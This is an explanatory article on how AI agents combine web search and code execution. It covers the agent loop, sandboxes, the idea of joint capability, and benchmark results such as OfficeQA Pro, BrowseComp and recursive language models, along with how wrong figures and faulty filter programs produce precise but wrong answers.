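# What AI agents can do when web search and code execution are combined

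## The two tools, the agent loop and what counts as a joint capability

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it gives an answer or reaches a limit. It acts by using tools, and two are now common: web search and code execution. Web search takes a query and returns links with extracts from the pages behind them, and a companion tool usually fetches the full text of a single page. Code execution runs programs that the model writes, normally in an isolated computing environment called a sandbox. An agent with both tools can complete some tasks that it cannot complete with only one, because of what passes between the model and its tools.

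### The agent loop

The model never runs a search or a program. It writes a request in a fixed format, with the name of a tool and the inputs for it, and other software does the work. That software is the harness. It offers the model its tools, passes results back and sets limits on time and on tokens, the word-sized pieces of text in which a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from the company that makes the Claude models, breaks the loop into five steps:

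1. The harness sends the model the user's message, with a list of tools and the inputs that each one accepts.
2. The model replies with one or more tool requests.
3. The harness runs those tools.
4. The harness sends everything back to the model: the original messages, the model's own reply and the results.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for as long as the model's replies contain tool requests.

Step 4 matters because the model's only memory of earlier rounds is the conversation sent back to it. Any search result or program output it needs later must therefore fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. The full record of messages, requests and results is called the transcript, and it is the main evidence of how an agent reached its answer.

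Anthropic runs the loop for search, page fetches and code on its own servers, so a single request can trigger several searches and programs before the programmer sees anything. The server stops this loop after a set number of rounds and marks the reply as paused. The programmer's software must then send the conversation back for the work to continue. If it doesn't, the agent can fail a task that its model could have finished.

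### One question, from search to answer

Suppose a user asks which month's rainfall in Porto varied most from year to year over the past ten years, and by how much. The model may have learned roughly what Porto's climate is like during training, but it is unlikely to have learned all 120 monthly totals, and the most recent ones may date from after its training ended.

Its first reply is therefore a search request, consisting mainly of a query such as, perhaps, "Porto monthly rainfall totals by year". In the version that Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes, each result contains a page's address, its title, some of its content and the date the site was last updated. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison of several companies or places can take ten or more.

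One of the results looks like a weather service's table, but the extract cuts it off, so the model fetches the page. The fetch tool takes an address and returns the full text of the page or PDF. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the address must already have appeared in the conversation, either in the user's message or in an earlier result. This is a security measure that stops the model from fetching addresses it has made up. The tool also can't read pages that JavaScript assembles in the browser, so it can't retrieve the table if the weather service displays it that way. Fetched text takes up space in the model's context, about 2,500 tokens for an average web page and about 125,000 for a research paper in PDF.

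The 120 figures are now in the conversation, but the sandbox has no internet connection and no access to the conversation, so the model has to copy them into the program it writes. (In newer versions of the search tool, a program can call search itself, which gives the data a second way into the sandbox.) Anthropic's *Code execution tool* takes a command or a program and returns whatever the program printed, any error messages, a code for success or failure, and references to any files saved for the user. The sandbox is a small Linux machine with one processor, 5 GiB of memory and a fixed set of Python libraries. There, the program sorts the totals by month and calculates the standard deviation, a measure of spread, for each of the twelve months. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and can correct the program in the next round.

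The model's fourth reply names the month, gives the spread and cites the page. It contains no tool request, so the loop ends. If the model miscopies a figure from the page into the program, the error is easy to miss because the program will still run and print a precise but wrong number.

### What each tool cannot do alone

Search cannot compute over what it finds. An agent that has the rainfall table but cannot run code must do the arithmetic step by step in its own text, where language models have been prone to errors. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *PAL*. They made a harder copy of GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 65.6% of the original problems when it wrote out its reasoning in words, but only 20% to 23% of the altered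 ones (the paper gives two slightly different figures). When it wrote a Python program and an interpreter ran it, it solved 72.0% of the original problems and about 61% of the altered ones.

Large numbers seem to cause failures mainly through arithmetic, which a calculator can help with, rather than by confusing the model about the problem itself. Gao and colleagues compared the written reasoning for 25 questions with and without the large numbers, and in 16 of them it was nearly identical. Even with the interpreter, more than a quarter of the original problems still came out wrong. Since an interpreter does not make arithmetic slips on numbers this size, most of these errors must come from the programs.

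A 2022 model is a poor guide to how often current models miscalculate, but models still use code for harder calculations. According to Anthropic, Claude does simple arithmetic directly and runs code in cases such as calculations with large numbers or many steps, or when the result must be precise.

By contrast, code run in a sandbox without a network connection can work only on what the model learned in training, text the model copies in from the conversation, and files the user has supplied. If last month's rainfall isn't in any of these, the program can't calculate it. Worse, the model can fill the gap with unreliable figures from its training, and the output will look just as exact as if they were right.

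The lack of a network is a design choice. Oracle's *Code Interpreter* also runs without external access. But in Inspect, the software Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test models, the tester decides whether a sandbox container has a connection, according to the *Standard Tools* section of the manual. With a connection, a program can download pages by itself, so "code execution alone" already includes a kind of web access. Any comparison between one tool and two has to state which kind of sandbox it used.

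### How the tools came together

Web search and code execution were first given to models separately. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only browser. At each step the model received a summary of its progress and part of the current page, then issued one command, such as running a Bing search, clicking a link or saving a passage as a reference. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, though it could not run code. Two similar methods from November 2022, PAL and Program of Thoughts, had models write programs in order to reason, but without access to the web. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reported an average gain of around 12% over reasoning in prose on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions. According to *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language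 Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), researchers then used prompts to get models to alternate between reasoning and action, later trained models on examples of tool use, and since 2024 have used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training rewards what works. Commercial products now offer both tools. UK AISI lists built-in search and Python execution for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic switches search on by default in its Managed Agents product and supplies code execution automatically when its newer search tool needs it to filter results.

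### What counts as a joint capability

Anthropic's *Tool combinations* justifies pairing the two tools on the grounds that search finds sources and code analyses them. An agent usually searches, then runs a program, and may search again if the program exposes a gap in the data. This workflow does not necessarily amount to a new capability, and the claim that it does can take a weaker or a stronger form.

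In the strict sense, a joint capability is a task that an agent can complete with both tools but not with either one alone. For example, suppose a household wants to know which of the electricity tariffs on sale this week would have cost it least over the past year, and gives the agent a smart meter file with 17,520 half-hourly readings. The tariffs are newer than the model's training data, so the agent has to find them on the web. Only a program can open the file, so with search alone the agent would have the prices but no readings to apply them to. With code alone, it could total the readings for each hour of the day but would have no current prices to multiply them by.

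The graded form is less strict and requires only that both tools together raise the success rate by more than the sum of their separate gains. The rainfall question fits this form. With search alone, an agent could find the table and work out the spreads in prose, sometimes correctly. With code alone, it would compute from remembered figures and occasionally get the right answer by luck. In an invented example, an agent answers 10 of 100 such questions without tools, 40 with search, 15 with code and 85 with both. The separate gains are 30 and 5, so if they simply added up, the agent would answer 45 questions correctly with both tools. The other 40 correct answers are the interaction, the part of the joint gain that the separate gains do not explain.

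A strict claim that a task is "impossible" holds only for a particular agent, under particular limits, on a particular date. A model trained last week might have this week's tariffs in its training data, and one with a huge context window and no token limit could in principle add up 17,520 readings in writing if someone pasted them into the conversation. The graded form of the claim is safer, and it can be tested.

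Many tasks that use both tools meet neither definition, so a transcript in which the agent calls both is weak evidence that it needed both. In one sample question from Anthropic's search documentation, the agent must find the current share prices of Apple and Google and then work out which has the better price-earnings ratio (share price divided by yearly earnings per share). The calculation is two divisions, which a current model can do without running code, so nearly all the gain comes from search.

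The tools can also duplicate each other. In *Can I use both web search and code execution tool?*, a thread on Google's forum, the developer Peter_Xie asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for the sum of the first 50 primes with both tools switched on. The agent could find the answer by running a short program or by finding a page that lists the sum. If it already has one tool, adding the other helps very little, so the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the two separate gains.

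The developer got no answer because Google's server rejected the request with a message that it did not support the two tools together, although Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to accept them. UK AISI records a related restriction, which is that Gemini 2.x models cannot combine Google's built-in search with other function tools, while Gemini 3 models can. A model may be able to use two tools and still have no joint capability because the software around it does not offer both at once. The capability therefore belongs to the whole system of model, tools and harness.

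### Two meanings of "emergent"

People often call such abilities emergent, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In writing about language models, an ability is usually called emergent if small models lack it and it appears as models grow. Hu and colleagues use the word in roughly this way when they credit models trained on massive amounts of text with "emergent strengths" in reasoning and writing.

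Engineers mean something else, and joint capabilities are emergent in their sense. Reich (2018), in *Two limitations of our knowledge of quality*, gives a definition. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the parts of a system, comp the operation that puts them together, and α some property. The property is compositional if there is a function comp_α such that

α(comp(S₁, …, Sₙ)) = comp_α(α(S₁), …, α(Sₙ)).

A property is compositional if its value for the whole can be calculated from its values for the parts. Mass is compositional, since a machine's mass is the sum of its parts' masses. If the value can't be calculated this way, the property is emergent. Reich's examples are the resonance frequency of an electrical circuit, which its separate components don't have, and security, since a system made of secure components may still be insecure.

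To apply this to agents, let α be the success rate on the tariff task, and treat the agent with search alone and the agent with code alone as the parts. The fit is a little loose because these two parts share a model, whereas the parts of a machine are separate objects. Suppose two agents both score zero with search alone and zero with code alone. Given both tools, one copies the tariffs correctly into its program and succeeds, while the other copies them incorrectly and fails. Their parts have the same scores but the wholes do not, so the score of the whole is not a function of the scores of the parts.

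Enabling a second tool in the harness can let an agent complete a task it couldn't do before, even if the model is no larger and otherwise unchanged.

A property that is emergent in this sense can still be predicted from other properties of the parts. An engineer can calculate a circuit's resonance frequency before building it, using the coil's inductance and the capacitor's capacitance. For the two imagined agents, the useful property would be how accurately each model copies figures from a page into a program, which neither one-tool score on the tariff task measures.

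## Finding data on the web and computing with it

The simplest way for an agent to combine the two tools is to search for numbers and then run code to calculate with them. Anthropic recommends this combination for questions such as how this quarter's earnings compare across the top five cloud providers. The main weakness is that the agent can put a wrong figure from the search into the program without noticing.

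### From question to answer

*FDABench* (2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for agents that analyse data. It divides the work into steps such as retrieving documents, extracting facts from them, computing, checking against outside knowledge and writing a report. Some steps cannot start until an earlier one has finished.

In a sample question from *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the research group of the software company Databricks, the agent must fit a straight line to US federal individual income tax receipts for fiscal years 1929 to 1942 and give the line's slope and intercept to three decimal places. It must use ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the data points.

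The agent first works out which figures it needs. Here it needs fourteen, one for each fiscal year, which at that time ran from July to June. The figures must cover only individuals and be net of refunds. A series that used calendar years or included corporations could look much the same but would give a different line.

The agent then has to find them. The benchmark's documents are issues of the Treasury Bulletin, a US government publication that came out monthly until 1982 and quarterly after that. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), which reuses the question, lists the July 1942 issue as the one with the answer, but the question itself doesn't specify an issue.

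Next, the agent has to turn the page into a clean list of fourteen pairs, each with a year and an amount, for the program to use. Issues from before 1996 are scans of printed paper, so software must recognise each digit and work out which row and column it belongs to.

The calculation itself is short. If x̄ is the average of the years and ȳ the average of the receipts, the slope b and the intercept a are

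b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

a = ȳ − b·x̄.

For the years 1929 to 1942, x̄ is 1935.5 and the denominator is 227.5. The numerator requires fourteen multiplications. A model can write them out, but it could make a mistake in any of them. Monthly figures for the same period would require 168 multiplications, which a program could do with the same few lines of code it needs for the yearly figures.

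Code also helps avoid rounding errors. The intercept is the line's value in the year zero, far outside the data, so a tiny change in the slope changes it a lot. An agent that rounds the slope to three decimals before calculating the intercept can shift the intercept by up to 0.0005 × 1935.5, or about 0.97, when the answer must be correct to the nearest 0.001. A program can keep the slope unrounded until the end if the model writes it that way. Agents often round too early, and *OfficeQA Pro* lists this among the main causes of the errors that remained even when agents had the right pages.

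The agent should check units and dates before answering. The answer must be in billions of dollars, so if the table is in millions and the program doesn't convert, the slope and intercept will both be a thousand times too large.

### With one tool and with both

As with the rainfall question, a model with only search has to do the arithmetic in writing, and one with only code has to recall the receipts from memory. An agent with both tools has to do neither. *OfficeQA Pro* did not test code alone, but it did test models without documents or tools. Every model got under 3% of the questions exactly right, while 17% to 24% of answers came within 5% of the correct figure. The models seem to remember old government statistics only roughly, so a regression on figures they recalled would give a believable line with the wrong decimals.

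Another sample question in the benchmark requires a figure that isn't in the bulletins. The agent must add up US defence spending for 1940 and for 1953, adjust both totals for inflation and find the difference. The 24 monthly amounts are in two bulletins, but the agent has to search the web for the price index from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. An agent with the bulletins and Python but no web access can only guess the index. About 22% of the benchmark's questions need a value from outside the bulletins, and 62% need analysis beyond basic arithmetic.

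### Scores on a century of Treasury reports

The benchmark has 133 questions about an archive of 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. By default, a numerical answer counts only if it is exactly right. Databricks removed questions that models could answer from memory, then those that two strong agents both answered correctly, so scores are low partly because the easier questions were taken out.

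The researchers tested three models in two ways. In the first, each model answered in a single call, sometimes with web search or the pages that held the data. In the second, the same models ran as agents in their makers' own harnesses, with file search, code execution and web search.

With web search alone, GPT-5.4's score rose from under 1% to 11.3%, and no model reached 12%. These scores probably understate what search can do, because Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of tokens before giving a final answer on about 80% of the questions. The other results, in percent correct, separate finding the pages from using them. "Parsed" means Databricks' software had already converted the PDFs to text.

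| What the model had | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pages as PDFs, single call with web search | 57.1 | 36.1 | 52.6 |
| Right pages as PDFs, agent with code | 54.9 | 60.9 | 39.1 |
| Right pages, parsed, single call with web search | 65.4 | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| Right pages, parsed, agent with code | 65.4 | 66.9 | 46.6 |
| Whole archive as PDFs, agent with code | 36.1 | 48.1 | 18.1 |
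| Whole archive, parsed, agent with code | 56.4 | 54.1 | 29.3 |

Even with parsed text, all the agents scored 9 to 17 points lower when they had to search the whole archive for the right pages than when they received them.

The effect of code is much less consistent. On parsed pages, GPT-5.4 got the same score in a single call as it did as an agent with code, while Opus 4.6 scored about ten points higher as an agent and Gemini about ten points lower. The models could write up to 50,000 tokens in the single-call tests, which is apparently enough to do much of this arithmetic in text. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code, though, because it changes the whole harness along with the code tool, and Gemini's loss may come from the harness. These tests also can't be used to calculate the interaction between search and code, since none of them gave a model code without documents.

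Databricks also built an agent with web search for outside facts, a Python environment and file search over the Treasury documents. It could take up to 200 steps per question. In an ablation of its search tools, combining file search, which matches text, with vector search, which finds passages of similar meaning, gave the best balance of quality and cost. That result is about locating passages in the archive and does not show how much Python or web search contributed.

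The same agent's score depended heavily on the quality of the parsed text. Its average across the three models was 50.4% with Databricks' own parser, and 38.4% and 31.1% with two others. Databricks sells its parser and so has an interest in this finding, but a misread table would plausibly make an exact answer wrong.

People find the search slow too. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA*, which describes the original version of the benchmark, reports that human solvers took an average of 50 minutes per question and spent most of that time locating the information. All three models in the table now have successors, but the problem remains. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* presents a new set of questions on 120,000 pages of US accounts from 1793 to 2024, and frontier agents still don't answer them with consistently high accuracy.

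### Which stage limits the chain

OfficeQA Pro mostly scores final answers. *The Amazing Agent Race* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) is designed to record where an agent goes wrong. Its 1,400 generated tasks chain Wikipedia pages, tool calls and arithmetic. Each task starts with a Wikipedia page and a riddle that doesn't name the pages or tools the agent needs. In one task, the agent has to identify Frankfurt from a description, look up its elevation (98 metres) and the number of universities nearby (20), and subtract one from the other in Python. The agent has 19 tools, including web search, Python and map services. The final answer is a single digit, so random guessing succeeds 10% of the time.

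In 800 of the tasks the steps form a simple sequence. The other 600 contain forks like the Frankfurt one, where two lookups start from the same fact and a later step combines the results. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet 4 model, solved 37.2% of the sequential tasks and 36.6% of all 1,400. (The paper's abstract gives the first figure for the full set.)

The abstract also puts navigation errors at 27% to 52% of trials and tool-use errors below 17%. The detailed breakdown shows a wider range for navigation, from 5% on the easiest sequential tasks to 59% on the hardest forked ones, and at most 15% for tool use. It covers one agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.4-mini. These are its results in percent of trials:

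| Tasks | Navigation error | Tool-use error | Computation error | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, easiest | 5.0 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Sequential, hardest | 52.0 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 24.0 |
| Sequential, all | 30.9 | 8.6 | 27.4 | 33.1 |
| Forked, all | 47.3 | 3.8 | 18.2 | 30.7 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents are good at using tools but bad at navigating. The table supports this conclusion for long tasks. On the easiest tasks, however, the agent nearly always reached the right pages, and computation errors were eight times as common as navigation errors. Across all the sequential tasks, the two kinds of error were almost equally common.

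The definitions also favour the paper's conclusion. A failed run counts as a navigation error if the agent opened fewer than half of the required pages, whatever else went wrong. It counts as a tool-use error only if the agent opened at least half of the pages but called the expected tools in fewer than half of the tool steps. The tool score doesn't depend on what the agent fed into the tools, so one run got a perfect score even though the agent opened only 1 of 14 required pages and called every expected tool on the wrong pages. All other failures count as computation errors, including runs that missed up to half of their pages.

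Agents can miss required pages and still answer correctly. On the forked tasks, 45% to 58% of correct answers came from runs that opened fewer than 30% of the required pages. In those runs, the agents inferred the inputs from the clues, for instance by looking up the elevation of a place that the riddle mentioned.

Runs where navigation went well are a better test of how much it matters. Codex CLI with the larger GPT-5.4 solved 37.1% of all sequential tasks, and 50.3% of those where it opened at least 80% of the pages and completed at least 80% of the tool steps. On forked tasks, it solved 31.7% both overall and in the successful-navigation group, though that group had only 60 tasks. Finding the pages therefore helps on sequential tasks, but about half of the runs that found them and called the right tools still ended in a wrong answer. Some of these runs went wrong at the end. In one, the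 agent opened every page, called every tool and got 88% of the intermediate values right, but combined them incorrectly and answered 3 instead of 5.

### How a wrong figure becomes a precise answer

When an agent computes with a wrong input, no error message appears. The opening example in *The Amazing Agent Race* contains such an error, apparently by accident. The task is to find the difference in elevation between the birthplaces of Apple's founders. The worked solution subtracts San Francisco's elevation (16 metres) from Green Bay's (177 metres) and returns 161 metres. The subtraction is correct, but Steve Wozniak was born in San Jose, and none of Apple's founders was born in Green Bay.

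An outdated figure is harder to spot than a wrong city, because it was once correct. The Treasury often publishes statistics first as estimates and revises them in later bulletins. For example, the September and December 2013 bulletins give different values for liabilities to foreigners in March, May and June of that year. *OfficeQA Pro* found that agents often settle on the first plausible number, even when told to use the most recent one.

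The tax example shows how much a revision can matter. If the 1942 receipts are too high by δ billion dollars, the slope rises by δ/35 and the intercept falls by about 55.2δ. An error of $10 million therefore moves the intercept by 0.55, which is 550 times the required precision, but the program still prints three decimals. The figure for fiscal 1942 in the July 1942 issue may well have been provisional, since the fiscal year had only just ended when the issue came out.

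An error also becomes more likely as the number of inputs grows. If an agent transfers each figure correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all fourteen annual figures right 87% of the time, but all 168 monthly figures right only 18% of the time. In practice, a single fault often causes many errors, as when a parser shifts a whole column. In the Databricks tests, agents working from the original PDFs failed 40% to 50% of the time because of parsing errors such as misread digits and misaligned tables.

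When the Databricks researchers tried to make agents look for revisions before computing, the agents often searched repeatedly until their context windows filled up. They then lost track of figures they had already confirmed and resorted to approximations as they ran out of steps.

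## Using code to run searches and filter the results

A long search can fill an agent's context window, as happened in the Databricks tests. To prevent this, the model can write a program that runs the searches, filters the results and prints only the relevant parts, so the rest never enters the context window.

### Two ways to check 200 pages

The search company Perplexity tried this on a task with 200 critical software vulnerabilities. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's "Search as Code" lets AI models write their own search pipelines*, the agent had to find the vendor's official advisory for each one, the affected product and the exact version that fixed the bug. An agent could do this in the ordinary loop or with a program:

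| Stage | Ordinary loop | Search called from code |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The model writes one query or a few. | The model writes a program with a list of queries and a loop. |
| Search | The harness runs the search and puts every result in the conversation. | The program runs the searches and stores the results as variables in the sandbox. |
| Reading | The model reads every page. | The program checks each page against a rule and keeps the lines that match. |
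| Return | The harness sends back the whole conversation, with every page so far. | The harness adds only what the program printed. |
| Next round | The model writes the next query. | The model reads the short output, then answers or changes the program. |

Perplexity's agent wrote a program with three stages. The program first ran parallel searches suited to the way vendors such as Mozilla and Google format their security bulletins. It then looked for gaps in its findings and searched again to fill them. Finally, it checked that each vulnerability was matched with the right product and version. By Perplexity's own figures, this took 85% fewer tokens than its standard search pipeline, and competing systems got less than a quarter of the data right.

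Anthropic calls its version dynamic filtering and makes it the default in the newer versions of its search tool, which work with Claude 4.6 and later models. The sandbox still doesn't need an open internet connection, because Anthropic's servers run the searches and return the results to the program.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose each of the 200 pages has 8,000 tokens, which is long for a web page. The model would have to read

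200 × 8,000 = 1,600,000 tokens.

If a program keeps the 150 relevant tokens from each page, the model reads

200 × 150 = 30,000 tokens,

or less than 2% as many.

The ordinary loop costs even more than this suggests, because the harness sends earlier pages back to the model in every round. If the agent opens one page per round, the model processes 8,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) tokens, or about 161 million. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count. Filtering doesn't change the search fee, which at Anthropic is $10 per 1,000 searches, or $2 for 200.

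The saving also makes possible some searches that would otherwise not fit in the context window. GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens would be full after 34 of these pages, but the 30,000 filtered tokens take up only about a ninth of it. Without a filter, the harness has to make room in another way. The harness in *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, removes all earlier tool calls and results when the context reaches 95,000 tokens, which here would be after about 12 pages. An agent looking for a single fact can often do without the earlier results, but one compiling a list of 200 items loses its earlier entries unless it has recorded them somewhere else.

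Another option is for a second, cheaper model to read each page. *UNIBROWSE* (2026) does this with a small Qwen model, which summarizes the page in response to the main model's query. This keeps the main model's context short, but a model still has to read all 1.6 million tokens. A program can scan text with almost no compute. It also visits every item on its list, whereas a model working page by page may stop early. The program can use the figures it finds directly, so the model doesn't have to copy them.

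### Anthropic's test of February 2026

Anthropic introduced the feature with a test of two models, each with and without filtering and with no other tools enabled. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, each with one answer that is deliberately hard to find on the web. The questions in DeepSearchQA have many correct answers, and the agent has to find them all. Its score, F1, combines precision P, the share of the agent's answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of correct answers that it found:

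F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

These are the results in Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), with the gains worked out from them:

| Benchmark and model | Without filtering (%) | With filtering (%) | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | 46.6 | 13.3 | 40% |
| BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | 45.3 | 61.6 | 16.3 | 36% |
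| DeepSearchQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6 | 59.4 | 6.8 | 13% |
| DeepSearchQA, Opus 4.6 | 69.8 | 77.3 | 7.5 | 11% |

Anthropic describes this as an average improvement of 11%, but that figure is in percentage points (the four gains average 10.98). The average relative gain is about 25%.

Scores rose less on DeepSearchQA than on BrowseComp here, the reverse of what we would expect if filtering mainly helps exhaustive searches. In contrast, Perplexity's new system beat its old one by 19.8 points on DeepSearchQA and only 5.5 on BrowseComp. The two companies started from different search tools, and how much a filter helps probably depends on how much irrelevant text the old tool returned.

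Input tokens fell by 24% on average, far less than in the example with 200 pages. Cost doesn't necessarily fall with them, because providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and the model has to write the filter program. If written tokens cost five times as much, a 2,000-token program must save more than 10,000 input tokens to reduce the total cost. When Anthropic weighted tokens by price, the total fell for Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks but rose for Opus 4.6, so Opus's gain in accuracy came with a higher cost.

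Anthropic was testing its own product and gives no margins of error. If it used all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, so the gains on that benchmark are unlikely to be noise. It is harder to tell whether the gains would be as large against another company's basic search tool. The test also had no condition with code alone, which is needed to measure the interaction between search and code.

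Newer models have far higher scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists BrowseComp scores of 91.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.8% for its own model, Beam. Beam's harness deletes old results, much as the one in *Jais 3* does. Scores from different harnesses aren't strictly comparable, but Beam's result suggests that an agent can do well on BrowseComp without filtering by code. It's unclear how much such filtering would improve the newest models' scores.

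### One search engine, three interfaces

*Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Tencent, provides independent evidence from a different test than Anthropic's. It compared three ways for an agent to use the same search engine. With "queries only", the model wrote queries and a fixed pipeline chose which passages to return. With "separate tools", the model controlled the pipeline's operations itself, such as retrieving, filtering and ranking, but usually needed a new round for each step that depended on the last. With "program", the model combined the same operations in short Python programs.

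They used BrowseComp-Plus, which takes 830 of the BrowseComp questions and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. These are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly:

| Model | Queries only | Separate tools | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54.9 | 57.7 | 62.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 44.9 | 47.1 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 33.4 | 23.3 | 48.4 |
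| GPT-5.6-Luna | 48.7 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| Hunyuan-4-Preview | 57.6 | 59.7 | 63.1 |
| Average | 47.9 | 48.1 | 55.5 |

Programs beat plain queries for all five models, and did so again on a second benchmark, InfoSeek-Eval, where the average score rose from 77.5% to 81.5%. The comparison with separate tools better isolates the effect of code, because both interfaces offered the same operations and kept earlier results available. In that comparison, programs had an average advantage of 7.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus, but most of it came from Qwen3.8-Flash, which did very badly with separate tools. Without Qwen, the advantage was 2.9 points.

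On BrowseComp-Plus, the model's last call contained an average of 34% fewer tokens than with plain queries. This measures how full the context was at the end of a run, so it is a poor guide to the total cost.

Programs seem to help partly because fixed pipelines lose evidence. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used plain queries, 42.7% of the passages that supported an answer reached the pipeline's last stage but never reached the model. Qian and colleagues replayed some of these runs, replacing one returned passage with a supporting one from the same page. When the original response had contained no supporting evidence, success rose by 16.7 points and the agent made 64% fewer searches afterwards. When it had contained some, there was no net gain in success.

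### Recursive language models

A program can filter any long text, including one that didn't come from a search. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a harness that treats the model's whole input as data for code to query. It works as follows:

1. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session that stays open between rounds.
2. The model receives only a short description of the input, such as its length and how to access it.
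3. The model writes code that searches the text or cuts it into pieces. The code can also send a piece to a language model with a question about it, which is why the method is called recursive.
4. The harness shows the model only the start of any long output, so the model has to keep large results in variables. A later version in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) cuts the output of each block of code at 20,000 characters.
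5. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or names the variable that holds it.

In one run, GPT-5 had to name the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival, using 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. It first wrote a program that searched for words such as "festival" and the names of regional dishes, and printed the text around each match. One match looked promising, so GPT-5 sent that document to a smaller model, which found the name. Two more calls confirmed the answer. The run cost about 8 cents.

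Zhang and colleagues gave 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions to GPT-5, each with 1,000 documents that were certain to include the necessary ones. They also used OOLONG, where the model must classify nearly every line of a long list and compare the totals, and a harder variant, OOLONG-Pairs, where it must list all pairs of users whose lines meet some condition. The scores are out of 100:

| Method with GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
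|---|---|---|---|
| Text placed directly in the context | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries as the context fills | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive harness, calls to other models disabled | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive harness, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive harness, up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

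GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents didn't fit in its context window. Nearly all of the improvement on that benchmark comes from storing the text outside the window and searching it with code. An ordinary coding agent with the text in a file did as well as the recursive harness, which also calls other models. Those calls matter more on the OOLONG tasks, where the answer depends on what each line means and keyword searches don't help much.

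The average BrowseComp-Plus question cost $0.99 with one level of calls. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having the cheaper GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would cost $1.50 to $2.75. But the documents were already collected, so the result shows how well the agent searches a given set of pages, not whether it would have found those pages on the web.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the work with two other models and only 20 questions per condition. On a simple task, finding one phrase in a long text, both models scored 100% when they read the text directly. With one level of calls, DeepSeek v3.2 fell to 85% and Kimi K2 to 90%, and DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. On OOLONG, Kimi fell from 86.6% to 60%. DeepSeek rose from 0% to 42.1%, but that gain is doubtful. According to Wang's notes, in an early run where DeepSeek scored zero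 without the harness, it had found the answers but written them in the wrong format. The OOLONG texts were also at most about 65,000 tokens long, so a model that could read them whole had little need for the harness.

*Recursive Language Models + Code Execution*, a blog post from November 2025, reports an early finding from a smaller experiment that combines the recursive design with search functions the program can call. On 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 10% in an ordinary search loop, 25% when a second model summarised the results, 35% to 40% with two more search tools, and 60% when it could also write code. The last increase is a difference of four or five questions.

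### Lost passages, awkward layouts and faulty programs

The same post includes simplified versions of the programs the model wrote, which show how a filter can go wrong. One program was meant to find articles on educational technology from 2011 to 2015 with at least three authors. It scanned 500 documents in 1.3 seconds and kept those that contained one of the years, a word on the topic and a list of names. The pattern for names requires at least two commas, so it would miss a line such as "by Anna Smith, Ben Jones and Carla Diaz". It also matches only full first names, so it would miss "J. Smith". The test for the year accepts any article that mentions 2013, even in a footnote.

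The model can't easily notice such a loss, because an empty result looks the same whether the page had nothing relevant or the filter removed the relevant passage. If a filter misses the relevant passage on 5% of pages, a list of 200 items will have about ten gaps. The program can at least list the pages that produced nothing, so the model can read a few of them or search again, as Perplexity's agent did. Keeping the unfiltered pages in the sandbox also helps, because the model can then run a corrected filter on them without a new search.

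Layout causes similar trouble. Another of the published programs looks for an athlete's height in the form "height: 1.93 m". It would miss a height given in feet, in centimetres or in a table with the unit in the heading, although a model reading the page would have no difficulty. Worse, the program then searches for athletes' heights in general and reports the first one it finds as "Athlete's height", even if it belongs to someone else.

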